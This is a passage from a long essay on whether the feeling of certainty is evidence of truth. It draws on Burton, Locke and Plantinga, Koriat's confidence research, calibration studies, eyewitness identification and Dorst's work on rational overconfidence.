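The neurologist Robert Burton reaches a similar conclusion from psychology. In *On Being Certain* (2008), he gives readers a paragraph that seems to make no sense. It says that a seashore is a better place than a street, that it is better at first to run than to walk, that birds seldom get too close and that a rock will serve as an anchor. When he supplies the word "kite", the paragraph suddenly makes sense. Readers feel that they understand it without deciding to, and they cannot get the earlier confusion back.

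Burton calls this the feeling of knowing, which for him includes certainty and conviction. In *The certainty epidemic* (2008), an extract from the book published in Salon, he argues that certainty is "a mental sensation that happens to us", not a conclusion people reach. In *The Certainty Bias*, a Scientific American interview, he compares it to the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal even to someone who has measured them. He says a thought is separate from the mind's involuntary judgment of it.

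If a person can feel certain without weighing the evidence, she cannot take her certainty as a sign that she has weighed it. Burton describes a lawyer at a party during the invasion of Iraq who was absolutely certain that he could shoot an enemy soldier, though he had never been in anything worse than a schoolyard fight. The lawyer felt that he knew himself, but he had never been in a situation that could have shown him whether he was able to shoot someone.

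Burton infers much more. He wants people to say "I believe" where they now say "I know", even about evolution, and to treat any untested or untestable idea as a personal vision. He advises readers to get away from a leader who sounds certain about a policy. He also writes that "Certainty is not biologically possible". He must mean that human brains cannot guarantee truth, since his subject is the feeling of certainty, which people do have. Huemer and most other present-day defenders of felt certainty would agree.

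None of this shows that the feeling of certainty is uninformative. Science-Based Medicine's *On Being Certain*, a review of Burton's book, goes further than his evidence allows when it says that certainty "has nothing to do with how right you are". Burton compares the feeling of knowing to hunger and thirst, which are also involuntary sensations, and thirst is quite a good sign that a person needs water. Readers of the paragraph feel sure that it is about a kite, and they are right.

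Burton's own theory implies that the feeling of certainty is informative. He says that the unconscious mind estimates how likely a thought is to be correct, and that a higher estimate produces a stronger feeling. If so, the feeling is only as reliable as the estimate, which might be very good or very bad. He also suggests that the feeling evolved to reward learning, which it could not do well if it came as readily for mistakes as for correct answers.

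One of Burton's favourite examples also counts against him. The Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan filled notebooks with theorems he was sure were correct. Some were wrong, and Burton says Ramanujan could not tell which. But mathematicians who later worked through more than 3,000 results found nearly all of them correct. Ramanujan's certainty had no resolution within the notebooks, since it could not separate the few wrong theorems from the rest, but it was still an excellent reason to expect that a theorem in them was true.

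Burton's rule about personal visions is reasonable if it concerns what the woman may ask other people to accept. It does not follow that her claim is neither right nor wrong, which is what Burton says of *Hamlet*. Either all minds are one or they are not, even if no one can find out which.

### Does reason rest on anything better?

Locke's critics reply that he relies on the kind of feeling he condemns. Barclay said that the inner light compels assent by its own clearness, as the basic principles of logic do. Locke gives much the same reason for trusting our grasp of simple truths, saying that such knowledge is irresistible and forces itself on the mind "like bright sunshine". Boespflug and Pasnau also quote a letter Locke wrote in 1695, the year he first planned the chapter on enthusiasm. In it he says that he had been reading the New Testament closely and that its teaching now seemed to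 him clearer than the noonday sun.

Locke answers that with a simple truth such as 2 + 1 = 3, the mind perceives that the ideas agree, as well as feeling compelled to believe it. Nobody can perceive such agreement in doctrines that believers themselves say are above reason. That is a real difference, but a person must still judge whether she perceives an agreement or only seems to, and a bad proof can look as clear as a good one. Boespflug and Pasnau say that on this point Locke can ultimately appeal only to compulsion.

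Plantinga (2000), in *Warranted Christian Belief*, defends faith by comparing it to memory and simple arithmetic. He says that someone who remembers having oatmeal for breakfast, or sees that 2 + 1 = 3, has nothing to go on except that the claim seems right. He calls this doxastic evidence and thinks that nobody needs more in such cases. He says the gospel seems true to a person with faith in the same way. On his account, she does not argue in Locke's circle, because she does not infer that the gospel is true from the strength of her belief. Hearing the gospel prompts the belief directly, much as seeing a tree prompts the belief that there is a tree.

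Plantinga also argues, in *Problems with the Classical Picture*, that the standard he finds in Locke and Descartes fails its own test. On that standard, a belief is justified only if it is self-evident, about one's own mind, evident to the senses, or supported by beliefs of those kinds. The standard itself does not seem to be any of the first three, and it is hard to see what beliefs of those kinds would support it. Odoj (2024) replies that this defeats only one version of the demand for evidence. Someone can give up the general standard and still ask why anyone should trust a particular kind of conviction.

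Locke's critics show that he cannot dismiss every belief that rests on seeming evident, since he would have to dismiss arithmetic too. But some of these beliefs may still be safer than others, and one way to compare them is by how much people disagree about them. When people are certain of incompatible answers, the share who are right cannot exceed the share who hold the most popular answer. If three sects have 60%, 30% and 10% of the believers, at most 60% are right. Nearly everyone who adds 2 and 1 gets 3, so in arithmetic the limit is close to 100%. The majority can still be wrong, but widespread disagreement proves that many people are, and people disagree far more about revelations than about sums.

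MacIntosh, in *Locke, Plantinga, and the Aquinas/Calvin Model*, points to another difference. Locke noticed that the senses check one another, so a man who doubts that a fire he sees is real can put his hand in it. Memory and knowledge of how the world works provide further checks, which often expose mistakes. MacIntosh thinks Plantinga would need to argue much harder to put a single religious practice on the same footing as the senses.

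Karbasizadeh's *Critical Examination of Plantinga's Defense of Christian Exclusivism* (2007) applies this to rival faiths. A Christian who knows that others are equally convinced of incompatible doctrines needs independent support for thinking that she has a special source of knowledge that they lack. Without it, he argues, their convictions defeat hers. Plantinga thinks she doesn't need such support, because a process working as God designed it can give her knowledge without it. But a member of any of the ten sects could give a similar account of their own faith, and at least nine of those accounts would be false.

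## The view that confidence is informative only where experience has trained it

Psychologists can measure how often conviction accompanies true beliefs and how often it accompanies false ones, at least for questions whose answers they know. Neither Huemer nor Locke tried to do this. The psychologists' results support the conditional view. Where experience has not trained the feeling of conviction, it can be worthless as evidence, or even stronger for false beliefs than for true ones.

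### How people know that they know

Someone who cannot name the Biblical character said to have lived 969 years may still feel sure that she would recognise the name. Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested whether this feeling is accurate. When people failed to answer a question, he asked them whether they would recognise the answer, and then gave them a multiple-choice test. In two small experiments, with 22 and 16 people, their predictions were fairly accurate. Many later studies have found the same, although the correlations are usually modest. (The answer is Methuselah.)

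Hart thought that the mind has a monitor that can detect whether an answer is in memory before retrieving it. In *Metamemory*, Koriat writes that this direct-access theory is attractive because it matches the experience of having a name on the tip of one's tongue, when a person seems to sense the name itself, and because it explains why the feeling of knowing an answer predicts recognizing it. If Hart was right, then "seeing" that one knows something is, at least for memories, more than the metaphor Locke took it for.

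Koriat rejects the theory. He argues that a person trying to remember a name recalls fragments, such as a first letter or a face, and feels more sure of knowing the name the more fragments she recalls and the more easily they come to mind. Wrong fragments strengthen the feeling as much as right ones, because she does not check whether they are correct. The feeling is usually accurate only because most of the fragments people recall are right.

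The two theories make different predictions about questions that bring mostly wrong fragments to mind. A monitor that detected the answer itself should still be accurate on these questions. Koriat (1995), in *Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing*, sorted general-knowledge questions by how readily they bring answers to mind and how often those answers are right. People who felt more strongly that they knew the answer were more likely to recognise it on ordinary questions, but less likely to on questions that mostly produce wrong answers.

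Experimenters can also change how sure people feel without changing what they know. In an experiment Koriat describes in *The subjective confidence in one's knowledge and judgements*, people answered a question, listed reasons for their answer and then said how confident they were. Those who had to list four reasons were less confident than those who had to list one, even though they had more support for their answer. A fourth reason is hard to find, and that difficulty seems to have affected their confidence more than the extra reasons did.

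Even if people infer that they know something, it can feel as though they simply perceive it. Koriat asks students how sure they are of their own names. They say 100%, but when he asks why, some say "I just know" and others give surprisingly weak reasons, such as that a girlfriend calls them Daniel. He thinks they are sure because the same name comes to mind quickly every time, however they think about it. They are aware only of the result of this process, so it feels like direct perception. A listener therefore can't learn how someone came to be sure from the reply "I just know", which many deluded patients also give.

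### Confidence as the past success of a clue

Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991) proposed in *Probabilistic Mental Models* that a person's confidence in an answer equals the past success rate of the clue that led to it. Their example is the question of whether Heidelberg or Bonn has more inhabitants. Someone who remembers the populations answers with 100% confidence. Anyone else looks for a clue that separates the two cities, starting with the one that has worked best in the past.

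Having a team in the top German football league is one good clue to a city's size. In West Germany in 1988–89, when only one of two large cities had such a team, that city was bigger 91% of the time. Someone who has learned this from experience should therefore choose the city with the team and be 91% confident. Neither Heidelberg nor Bonn had a team, so to compare them she has to try other clues until one distinguishes them, perhaps that Bonn was the capital. If none does, she guesses and is 50% confident.

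On this theory, a person's confidence should match her accuracy if the questions are a fair sample of the world in which she learned her clues, and exceed it if someone picked the questions for being tricky. Quiz writers like to ask whether New York or Rome is farther north, which almost everyone gets wrong (it is Rome). They would not ask about Berlin and Rome, because that question is too easy. Many experiments had found people overconfident, but Gigerenzer and colleagues said that none had used a random sample of questions from a defined set.

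They therefore compared the two kinds of question. They drew 25 of West Germany's 65 large cities at random and asked 80 students which city was bigger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study. A second experiment used 97 different students and a new sample of cities.

| Questions | Answers right | Average confidence | Overconfidence (percentage points) |
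|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment, picked | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 |
| First experiment, random | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 |
| Second experiment, picked | 56.2% | 71.6% | 15.4 |
| Second experiment, random | 75.3% | 78.1% | 2.8 |

Overconfidence vanished on the random questions in the first experiment and nearly vanished in the second. But the random questions were easier, and people tend to be more overconfident on hard questions. When the researchers took 50 city questions that were as hard as the general-knowledge ones, the students were just as overconfident on them. This shows that the subject matter did not cause the difference, but not whether trickiness or difficulty did.

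Better evidence on that point comes from an earlier study by other researchers, which Gigerenzer and colleagues reinterpret. Participants predicted basketball games and answered general-knowledge questions. They were less overconfident about the games, even though the games were harder. Unlike general-knowledge questions, future games can't be picked for being misleading, because nobody knows the results yet.

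Even on the random questions, students in the first experiment who said they were 100% sure were right only 91% of the time. In the second experiment, 67 of the 97 students estimated that some of the answers they had marked 100% were wrong. Most of them explained that they had been certain of each answer, but knew that a few would be wrong and could not tell which. A person can therefore feel certain of a claim while knowing that her certainty is sometimes mistaken.

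### Koriat's self-consistency model

The football clue works alone, but people often have several considerations in mind. In Koriat's self-consistency model, a person who has to choose between two answers does the following:

1. She draws a small sample of considerations from memory. These may be facts, images or vague associations, and each favours one answer.
2. She chooses the answer that most of them favour.
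3. She takes the extent to which they agree as her confidence. She doesn't go back over them, but relies on signs of agreement such as how quickly and easily she decided.

One of Koriat's questions is whether the capital of Australia is Sydney or Canberra. Suppose seven in ten of the considerations people might think of favour Sydney, because it is famous and appears in films, and each person draws five of them. Someone who draws four for Sydney and one for Canberra will answer Sydney, and 80% of her considerations support that answer.

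Of a large group of people, 84% will draw a majority of considerations for Sydney, and on average 77% of their considerations will favor it. The other 16% will draw a majority for Canberra, but on average only 64% of their considerations will favor it, because a sample that goes against the general trend usually splits three to two. The people who are wrong are therefore more confident on average than the people who are right. If Sydney were the capital, the percentages would be the same, but the more confident group would be right, and people would seem good at knowing when they are right.

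The model therefore implies that a person's confidence follows what most people would answer. People with similar experience draw on much the same pool of considerations. When that pool strongly favours one answer, most people choose it, and they tend to be confident because the considerations they draw on agree. Truth affects their confidence only because true answers usually have more considerations in their favour.

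### Sixteen experiments on right and wrong majorities

Koriat tested this prediction in *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (2018) by bringing together 16 experiments, most already published. Eleven came from his own laboratory and five from other researchers. In each, people chose between two answers and said how confident they were. Koriat then separated the questions that most people got right from those that most people got wrong.

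The tasks included matching foreign words to their English meanings, comparing the lengths of lines, answering geography questions and predicting which of two things other people would prefer. In one memory experiment, people studied sentences such as "The hungry python caught the mouse" and later had to say whether they had seen "The hungry python ate the mouse".

In all 16 experiments, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered wrongly on questions that most people got right, and less confident on questions that most people got wrong. The last two experiments, which tested memory for lists of words, fit this description only loosely. Their misleading items were words that had not been on a list but were closely related to it, and people judged 56–57% of them correctly. They were still surer of their mistakes on these words than of their correct answers.

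In a further study, Koriat drew questions from five of these tasks, choosing half that most people would get right and half that most would get wrong. He gave them to 120 students and analysed 124 questions. On the 62 that most students got right, accuracy was 69% and average confidence 70%. On the 62 that most got wrong, accuracy was 31% and average confidence was still 70%.

Their average confidence in right and wrong answers shows the same reversal:

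| Questions | Confidence in right answers | Confidence in wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Most students right | 71.7% | 64.9% |
| Most students wrong | 66.6% | 70.8% |

These differences were only a few points, so confidence was a weak signal even on the questions where it was higher for right answers. Over all 124 questions, it was almost useless for separating right answers from wrong ones. When Koriat counted the popular answer as correct, whether or not it was true, confidence became informative, and 114 of the 120 students tended to be more confident when they agreed with the majority. Confidence was highest on questions that nearly everyone got right or nearly everyone got wrong, and lowest where opinion was evenly split.

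Other theories can also explain the reversal. The researchers who ran the word-list experiments suggest that people confidently accept a closely related word because it resembles what they remember. Koriat does not claim to have settled the matter. But according to all the theories he discusses, people have no direct access to the truth of their answers.

A few people may know an answer outright. After one of Koriat's experiments, a participant told him he had known that Australia's capital was Canberra because he had lived there for most of his life. Koriat thinks such people may explain why confidence was still very slightly informative across all the questions. A lone dissenter who is certain may therefore have special knowledge, but his certainty alone does not show that he does.

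### When to trust an expert's intuition

So far, the experiments have dealt mostly with questions that anyone might answer. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, asked when professionals can trust their intuitions. Daniel Kahneman was best known for studying errors of judgement, while Gary Klein admired the skill of people such as fire commanders. They expected to disagree but ended up with the same two conditions:

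- The environment must be regular enough to contain clues that really do go with the outcome.
- The person must have had the chance to learn these clues, through long practice and quick, clear feedback.

Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests showed it, but at first could not explain how they knew. Researchers asked them about particular cases and identified the clues they were using, some of which were not yet in the medical literature. These nurses are a counterexample to Locke's assumption that any assurance beyond a person's proofs comes from her inclinations.

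Stock pickers and long-term political forecasters may be just as confident as the nurses, but they fail the first condition. If public information could show that a share would rise, the share's price would already reflect it. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do no better than newspaper readers, and Kahneman and Klein attribute this to the unpredictability of history rather than to any lack of effort.

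Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who often had a hunch that a particular patient was about to develop typhoid. He would then examine the patient's tongue with unwashed fingers, which infected the patient and made the hunch come true. Similarly, the man who believes that his neighbour is signalling to him might bang on the wall in reply, and then take the neighbour's odd reaction as confirmation.

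Good feedback doesn't always remove the feeling of certainty. As a young psychologist in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt he could tell how well each would do. Reports from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, yet he felt just as sure about each new candidate. His case suggests that people may have to look at their record and deliberately discount the feeling, because it may not adjust by itself.

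For this reason, Kahneman and Klein say that there is "no subjective marker" that separates correct intuitions from faulty ones, and advise people to examine the environment and their history of learning from it instead. They add that people are often confident because their information is consistent, even if it is poor, which fits Koriat's model. Five considerations that all come from one mistaken assumption will agree with each other, but together they give no more support than one. The man's flickering porch light, parked van and late phone call support his suspicion only because he interprets each of them by assuming the suspicion is true.

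Skill in one task may not carry over to another, even a similar one. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. John Nash's ideas about supernatural beings may have come to him the same way his mathematics did, but on the conditional view this does not make them equally credible. A mathematician learns which of his hunches are good because some lead to proofs and others fail. Nash had received no comparable feedback on which of his ideas about messages from space were right.

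### Are misleading questions too rare to matter?

Koriat largely accepts the objection that few real questions are as misleading as the ones he chose. He points out that it is easy to write questions that half of people get wrong, but hard to write many that most people get wrong. When he drew pairs of European countries at random and asked which was larger, people got nearly 80% right. He thinks people rely on agreement among their considerations because it is quick and usually works in the world they have adapted to.

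But misleading questions are not always very rare. In five of the 16 experiments, which asked people to predict other people's answers, Koriat did not try to include misleading questions. Even so, on 41 of the 250 questions, or about one in six, most people gave the wrong answer.

A minority of misleading questions can make certainty much less informative. Suppose a person answers 600 questions by drawing five considerations at random for each and going with the majority, and feels certain when all five agree. On 500 of the questions, 70% of the available considerations favour the truth, and on the other 100, 70% favour the wrong answer. She will be certain about 102 times and right about 84 of those times, or 82%. She will be right on 72% of all the questions, so her certainty adds only a little information. She is about 1.8 times as likely to feel certain when she is right as when she is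 wrong. Without the misleading questions, this likelihood ratio would be about 13.

Waiting until even more considerations agree would hardly help, because on misleading questions more agreement only makes her surer of the wrong answer. Her accuracy when certain could not rise above 83%, the share of questions that are not misleading. If half the questions were misleading, her certainty would be no evidence that she was right.

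This gives the conditional view a fairly exact answer about claims that nobody can check. A person's certainty may show that her considerations agree, but its value as evidence depends on how often such agreement leads to a true belief. Researchers can find this out for the sizes of cities by drawing questions at random, but not for the woman's claim that all minds are one. Huemer would still let her trust how it seems to her, but Kahneman and Klein would answer that without valid clues and a chance to learn them, an intuition can be right only by luck.

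Their answer may be too strict, because a person can use a trained ability without getting feedback on that particular use. Someone who takes a dislike to a stranger on a train has spent her life learning about other people's faces and tones of voice. Koriat thinks that evolution, as well as learning, has made people's basic judgements accurate. Her hunch may therefore deserve some weight. It is much harder to say what experience could have trained the woman to recognise the unity of minds, or the man to recognise coded signals.

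The rarity of misleading questions is also only limited reassurance, because people don't question their convictions at random. They rarely wonder whether to trust their certainty about their own names. They usually ask when a claim is strange or when someone sensible disagrees with them, which may well select for misleading questions, much as a quiz writer does.

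## How closely confidence matches accuracy when answers can be checked

People are right more often when they feel surer, but their accuracy rises less than their confidence does. Most of the evidence comes from calibration studies, in which participants answer many two-choice questions and rate their confidence in each answer from 50% for a guess to 100% for certainty. The researchers then plot the share of right answers at each level of confidence as a calibration curve.

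If accuracy is plotted against confidence, the slope of the curve shows whether people's confidence is evidence that they are right. If the curve were flat, people would be right as often when guessing as when certain.

People are right more often when they are more confident, but their accuracy rises more slowly than their confidence. In Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), when people said they were 70% sure, they were right about 60% of the time. When they said 90%, they were right about 75% of the time, and when they said they were certain, they were right about 80% of the time.

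Suppose these people got 65% of all their answers right. The odds that an answer was right were then 13 to 7 overall, and 4 to 1 when the person said she was certain. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2, so feeling certain of a quiz answer is real but weak evidence that it is right.

Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips reviewed the early research in *Calibration of Probabilities*. The summary of their 1981 version, reprinted on the blog Daily Speculations in 2023, describes overconfidence in most tasks and among many kinds of participant, with weather forecasters the main exception. People did worst when asked for a range that they were 98% sure contained a quantity. The true value fell outside the range 20 to 50% of the time, instead of the expected 2%.

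The review also found that people are more overconfident on harder questions and underconfident on very easy ones. The switch comes at roughly the point where they get 75% of answers right. Psychologists call this the hard-easy effect. When a study finds that people are overconfident, the result may therefore come as much from the questions as from the people, as the experiments on randomly chosen cities also suggested.

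### Three kinds of overconfidence

Don Moore and Paul Healy argued in *The Trouble with Overconfidence* (2008) that researchers had been using "overconfidence" to mean three different things. Overestimation is thinking one's performance was better than it was. Overplacement is thinking one ranks higher among other people than one does. Overprecision is being too sure that a particular belief is true.

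Difficulty increases overestimation but reduces overplacement. On a very hard quiz where everyone gets 3 out of 10, a student might know that she did badly but not quite how badly, and guess that she got 4. She knows even less about the others, so she guesses that they got an ordinary 5. She has overestimated her score and placed herself too low. On a very easy quiz where everyone gets 9, she might guess 8 for herself and 7 for the others, which underestimates her score and places her too high.

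Overprecision is the most robust of the three kinds of overconfidence, because Moore and Healy found it on both easy and hard quizzes. It also matters most to the woman who is sure that all minds are one, since she isn't comparing herself with other mystics.

Overplacement is hard to establish. In a 2005 experiment, Erik Hoelzl and Aldo Rustichini had groups vote on whether a bonus should go to the top half of scorers on a vocabulary test or to anyone who rolled a 4, 5 or 6 on a die. When the test was hard and the money was real, most people voted for the die, as if they expected to do worse than the others. Protte (2025) repeated the experiment online in *Explaining Apparently Inaccurate Self-assessments of Relative Performance*, and nearly three-quarters voted for the test.

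Only half of them could finish in the top half, but that does not prove anyone was irrational. Suppose three-quarters of a group get a sample question right, including everyone who will finish in the top half. Each of these people has a two-in-three chance of winning the bonus through the test, so they should all vote for the test. In Protte's study, people's results on the sample questions helped predict their votes. Some who chose the test also said they preferred to have control over the result.

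### Telling real videos from AI-made ones

Judging whether a video is real is a good test because people do it every day and seldom find out whether they were right. In *Sure Enough to Share*, Xue, Qian and colleagues (2026) showed 973 American adults 18 short silent videos of everyday scenes, half of them real and half made by AI video generators such as Sora 2 and Veo 3. Participants classified 62.5% correctly, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

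On average, participants seemed to know how accurate they were. Before starting, they expected to get 62% right, and their average certainty about individual videos was 64%. Their only clear bias was ranking themselves about 13 percentile points too high relative to others.

But these averages hide large errors in both directions. The least accurate quarter of participants were right 45% of the time and 62% certain on average. The most accurate quarter were right 82% of the time and 67% certain. The two groups differed by 37 points in accuracy but only 5 points in certainty, so a listener could hardly have told the good judges from the bad by how certain they were. People who rated their own AI literacy highly did somewhat better than the rest, but they overestimated their performance by more.

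The study may also understate overprecision, because participants could rate their certainty anywhere from 0 to 100%, although a pure guess between two options is right half the time. Anyone who wrote 0% to mean "no idea" should have written 50%, and their answer lowered the average certainty.

### When to believe a confident eyewitness

Witnesses have to remember an event they saw once, often without expecting to need the details. Luna and Martín-Luengo (2012), in *Confidence–Accuracy Calibration with General Knowledge and Eyewitness Memory Cued Recall Questions*, showed 53 psychology students a three-minute film clip of a bank robbery. The students then answered general-knowledge questions and questions about the robbery, such as what the robber was holding in the car. They had to produce the answers themselves, as in a police interview.

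After the researchers removed two very easy general-knowledge questions, the students' answers were right on 46% of the general-knowledge questions and 43% of the robbery questions. Their average confidence was 47% on the general-knowledge questions, which nearly matched their accuracy, but 53% on the robbery questions. They were about equally sure of their correct answers on both sets, but much surer of their mistakes about the robbery. Confidence was still a useful guide to which answers were right, though less so for the robbery. A likely reason is that people have years of experience testing their general knowledge but almost none testing their memory of crimes.

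Identifying a face is a different task, and here psychologists have become more willing to trust confident witnesses. John Wixted and Gary Wells reviewed the research in *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (2017). They concluded that an adult witness who picks out the suspect with high confidence is very likely to be right, provided that the police follow certain rules:

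- The line-up contains one suspect, and everyone else in it is known to be innocent.
- The suspect does not stand out.
- The police warn the witness that the culprit may not be there.
- The officer running the line-up does not know who the suspect is.
- It is the witness's first attempt to identify this suspect, and the police record how sure she is at once.

In laboratory studies that met these conditions, highly confident witnesses who chose the suspect were right well over 90% of the time. Unsure witnesses made many more mistakes. So the woman who is certain that the killer is number three has some reason to trust her certainty if the line-up was fair and she felt sure straight away.

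However, this accuracy depends on the base rate, which is how often the culprit is in the line-up (typically half the time in these experiments). If confident witnesses are right 95% of the time under those conditions, their confidence has a likelihood ratio of 19. If the police were less careful about whom they suspected, and the culprit was in only one line-up in five, a suspect identified with the same confidence would be guilty only 83% of the time.

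Researchers also disagree about whether a poor view makes a witness's confident identification less reliable. Semmler, Dunn and colleagues argued in 2018 that distance or a short glimpse makes people worse at recognising a culprit but does not make highly confident identifications less reliable, because fewer witnesses end up highly confident. Giacona, Lampinen and Anastasi reported in 2021 that poor conditions can lower the accuracy of confident identifications, even when the police run the line-up properly.

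Confidence at trial is a much poorer guide, because by then it may have grown for reasons unrelated to memory. In a 1998 study by Gary Wells and Amy Bradfield, participants watched a security video and then tried to pick the gunman from photographs that did not include him, so everyone who chose someone was wrong. The experimenter told some of them, "Good, you identified the suspect." These people later remembered having been more certain when they chose, and having had a better view, than people who received no comment.

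The same thing happens in real cases. The legal scholar Brandon Garrett read the trial records of 161 people whom eyewitnesses had wrongly identified and DNA tests later cleared. In 57% of the cases, the witness had not been certain at first. That hesitation at the first line-up was the useful evidence, and jurors who saw only a confident witness in court could not detect it.

### What gets lost between an answer and a confidence rating

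Even in very simple tasks, people's confidence usually reflects only part of the information behind their answers. Suppose someone has to say whether a faint patch of light appeared on the left or the right, and she is right 69% of the time. Some glimpses are clearer than others. On the standard model of such tasks, if she were always surest when her glimpse was clearest, she would be right 79% of the time on the half of her answers she was surer of, and 59% of the time on the other half. For most people, the gap is smaller.

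Psychologists measure how much information is lost between a person's answers and her confidence in them. They work out how good at the task an ideal rater would have to be to separate right answers from wrong ones as well as her confidence does, then divide that by how good she actually is. Fleming and Lau call the result metacognitive efficiency. A value of 1 means that her confidence uses all the information that went into her answers. Most people score below 1, which psychologists call metacognitive inefficiency. Possible causes, which Shekhar and Rahnev reviewed in 2021, include random noise that enters while a person is forming the rating and the influence of factors unrelated to whether she is right.

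A person's certainty can be less reliable than their judgement. Someone may be excellent at spotting faint lights or reading faces but have little sense of which of their answers to trust.

### Can people learn to be better calibrated?

Practice with feedback quickly improves calibration. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for Calibration*, gave people 11 sessions of 200 questions, with a detailed report on their calibration after each session. People improved considerably, almost entirely right after the first report. In a second experiment, three sessions worked just as well. But the gain carried over only modestly to several similar tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants had used probabilities well on some of the tasks before training.

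It is unclear whether training improves the feeling of certainty itself. According to *Categorical Confidence*, the few methods that had reduced overconfidence included giving people feedback and asking them why their answer might be wrong, and these may simply have led people to give lower numbers. Someone who learns to say 80% wherever she used to say 100% may improve her calibration but not her resolution.

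Stone and Opel (2000) separated the two skills by training people to judge slides of paintings. Participants given feedback on their own calibration became better calibrated, but their resolution did not improve. Participants taught about art improved their resolution, apparently because they could better tell which of their answers were more likely to be right, but they also became more overconfident.

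The best-calibrated people tend to be professionals who get constant feedback on one kind of question. When weather forecasters give a 70% chance of rain, it rains 70% of the time, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty*. Expert bridge players and professional oddsmakers also show little or no overconfidence, according to the textbook *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*.

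Political forecasters can be well calibrated too. In one tournament, thousands of people forecast the outcomes of hundreds of events over three years. As news came in, their confidence and accuracy rose at about the same rate. On average they were overconfident by only about 3 percentage points, though by more when they were most confident, and training reduced their overconfidence. These forecasters knew that every question would have a definite answer and that they would be scored. Their success does not show that they would be well calibrated about a neighbour's intentions, let alone about the nature of minds.

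### Dorst's challenge: can rational people be badly calibrated?

The philosopher Kevin Dorst asked several dozen people questions such as whether Rome or Madrid has more inhabitants. Their average confidence was 64%, and 44% of their answers were right. Dorst (2020) argues in *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* that this doesn't show they were irrationally overconfident, because nobody measured how sure their evidence justified them in being. Many psychologists would conclude that they were, but the survey compared their confidence with the truth, and a rational person can be wrong. For example, a girl who learns geography from an outdated textbook may believe exactly what she should and still fail the exam.

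His clearest example is an urn of 100 misprinted coins, of which 60 have heads on both sides and 40 have tails on both. Someone will draw one coin and toss it ten times. A rational person should be 60% confident that each toss will land heads. But all ten predictions will come true if the coin has two heads, and none will if it has two tails. She therefore knows in advance that she will be badly calibrated, even though it would be irrational to say anything other than 60%.

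This happens because the ten predictions are either all right or all wrong, so they are a single test of her judgement. If she made one prediction for each of many separate draws, about 60% would come true. Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982), in *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, had already shown that, without feedback, people should expect to be well calibrated on events of this kind only if they regard the events as independent. Anyone checking their own record has to allow for this, because a person who gets 20 details of a party right by trusting one friend's account has had one success, not 20.

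Most quizzes are not like the urn, so Dorst needs a more general argument. In *Being Rational and Being Wrong*, Dorst (2023) imagines Bianca, who can tell from a coin's markings exactly how biased it is. She predicts how a large number of coins will land, always with the right degree of confidence, so she is perfectly calibrated over all her tests. On some tests, though, few of her predictions come true. Some of these tests have many nearly fair coins, which she can see and allow for. On others, the coins happen to land against the odds, which she could not have foreseen.

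In Dorst's simulations, a flawless judge named Bianca had an average confidence of 72.7% on tests where 60% of her predictions came true, and 77% on tests where 90% did. Such a judge therefore seems overconfident on hard tests and underconfident on easy ones, a pattern called the hard-easy effect.

The argument also makes the results for the video-watchers less striking. Each of them saw only 18 videos, so even if they had all been equally skilled, luck would have given their scores a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points. The actual figure was just under 14. Many people in the bottom quarter were probably unlucky, and they could not have sensed it.

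Dorst argues that learning how hard a test was can reverse what a calibration result means. In Dorst's example, an observer starts out 37.5% confident that a man called Calvin is substantially overconfident. Calvin is 80% sure of each of 50 answers, and 70% of them turn out to be right, which raises the observer's confidence to 78%. If the observer also learns that the test was tricky enough that a rational person would be right 10 percentage points less often than she expected, the same result should instead lower that confidence to 22%.

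He also applies this to overprecision. A person who gives a range that she is 90% sure contains the length of the Amazon is, in effect, 95% sure that it is no shorter than the lower figure and 95% sure that it is no longer than the higher one. If only 75% of claims held with 95% confidence are true on hard questions, even for rational people, then her range should miss the answer at least 44% of the time. Researchers often find that such ranges miss about 50% of the time. So even overprecision, the most robust kind of overconfidence, is well established only as a fact about how often people are wrong, not as evidence that they are irrational.

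Dorst then showed 200 Americans random pairs of the 20 largest US cities and asked which city in each pair was bigger. He analysed the answers of 199 participants and counted a question as easy if more than 75% of people got it right.

| Questions | Average confidence | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| All | 79.8% | 68.0% |
| Easy | 84.7% | 92.1% |
| Hard | 75.1% | 45.2% |

Dorst points out that sorting questions by how many people got them wrong guarantees some apparent overconfidence on the hard ones. But real people's confidence was still less informative than a flawless judge's on tests of the same difficulty. He got a close match by adding random errors to the judge's confidence, with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. That is very large on a scale of only 50 to 100%, so in his model people are rational on average but often far off on any particular question.

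It also rarely produced tests as hard as the real one, with only 183 of 8 million simulated tests having a score of 51.5% or less. Dorst therefore tried a model in which people's evidence is sometimes misleading about a whole subject, and this model fitted well with random errors half as large. He thought of that comparison only after seeing the data, and says readers should discount it accordingly.

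His argument also assumes that people generally choose the answer their evidence favours and make mistakes only in how sure they are of it. Otherwise, a low score could be a sign of bad reasoning. The assumption is plausible for questions about the sizes of cities, but much less so for wishful thinking or delusion, where people may choose an answer their evidence doesn't favour.

The challenge does not overturn the calibration results. People who said they were certain were wrong about 20% of the time, whether or not they had reasoned badly. Dorst accepts that calibration scores are a great guide to how wrong a person's past judgements were, and so to how that person can improve. If the woman or the man wants to know whether a belief is true, learning that their certainty is rational would tell them less than it seems to, because Georgie, the girl with the outdated textbook in Dorst's example,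 is also rational, even though her belief is wrong.

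## Experiments that make claims feel true without evidence

People who solve a puzzle in a flash of insight are usually right more often than people who work out the answer step by step. But psychologists can produce such flashes for wrong answers, and they can make a claim seem truer by repeating it or using a word game.

### How often sudden answers are right

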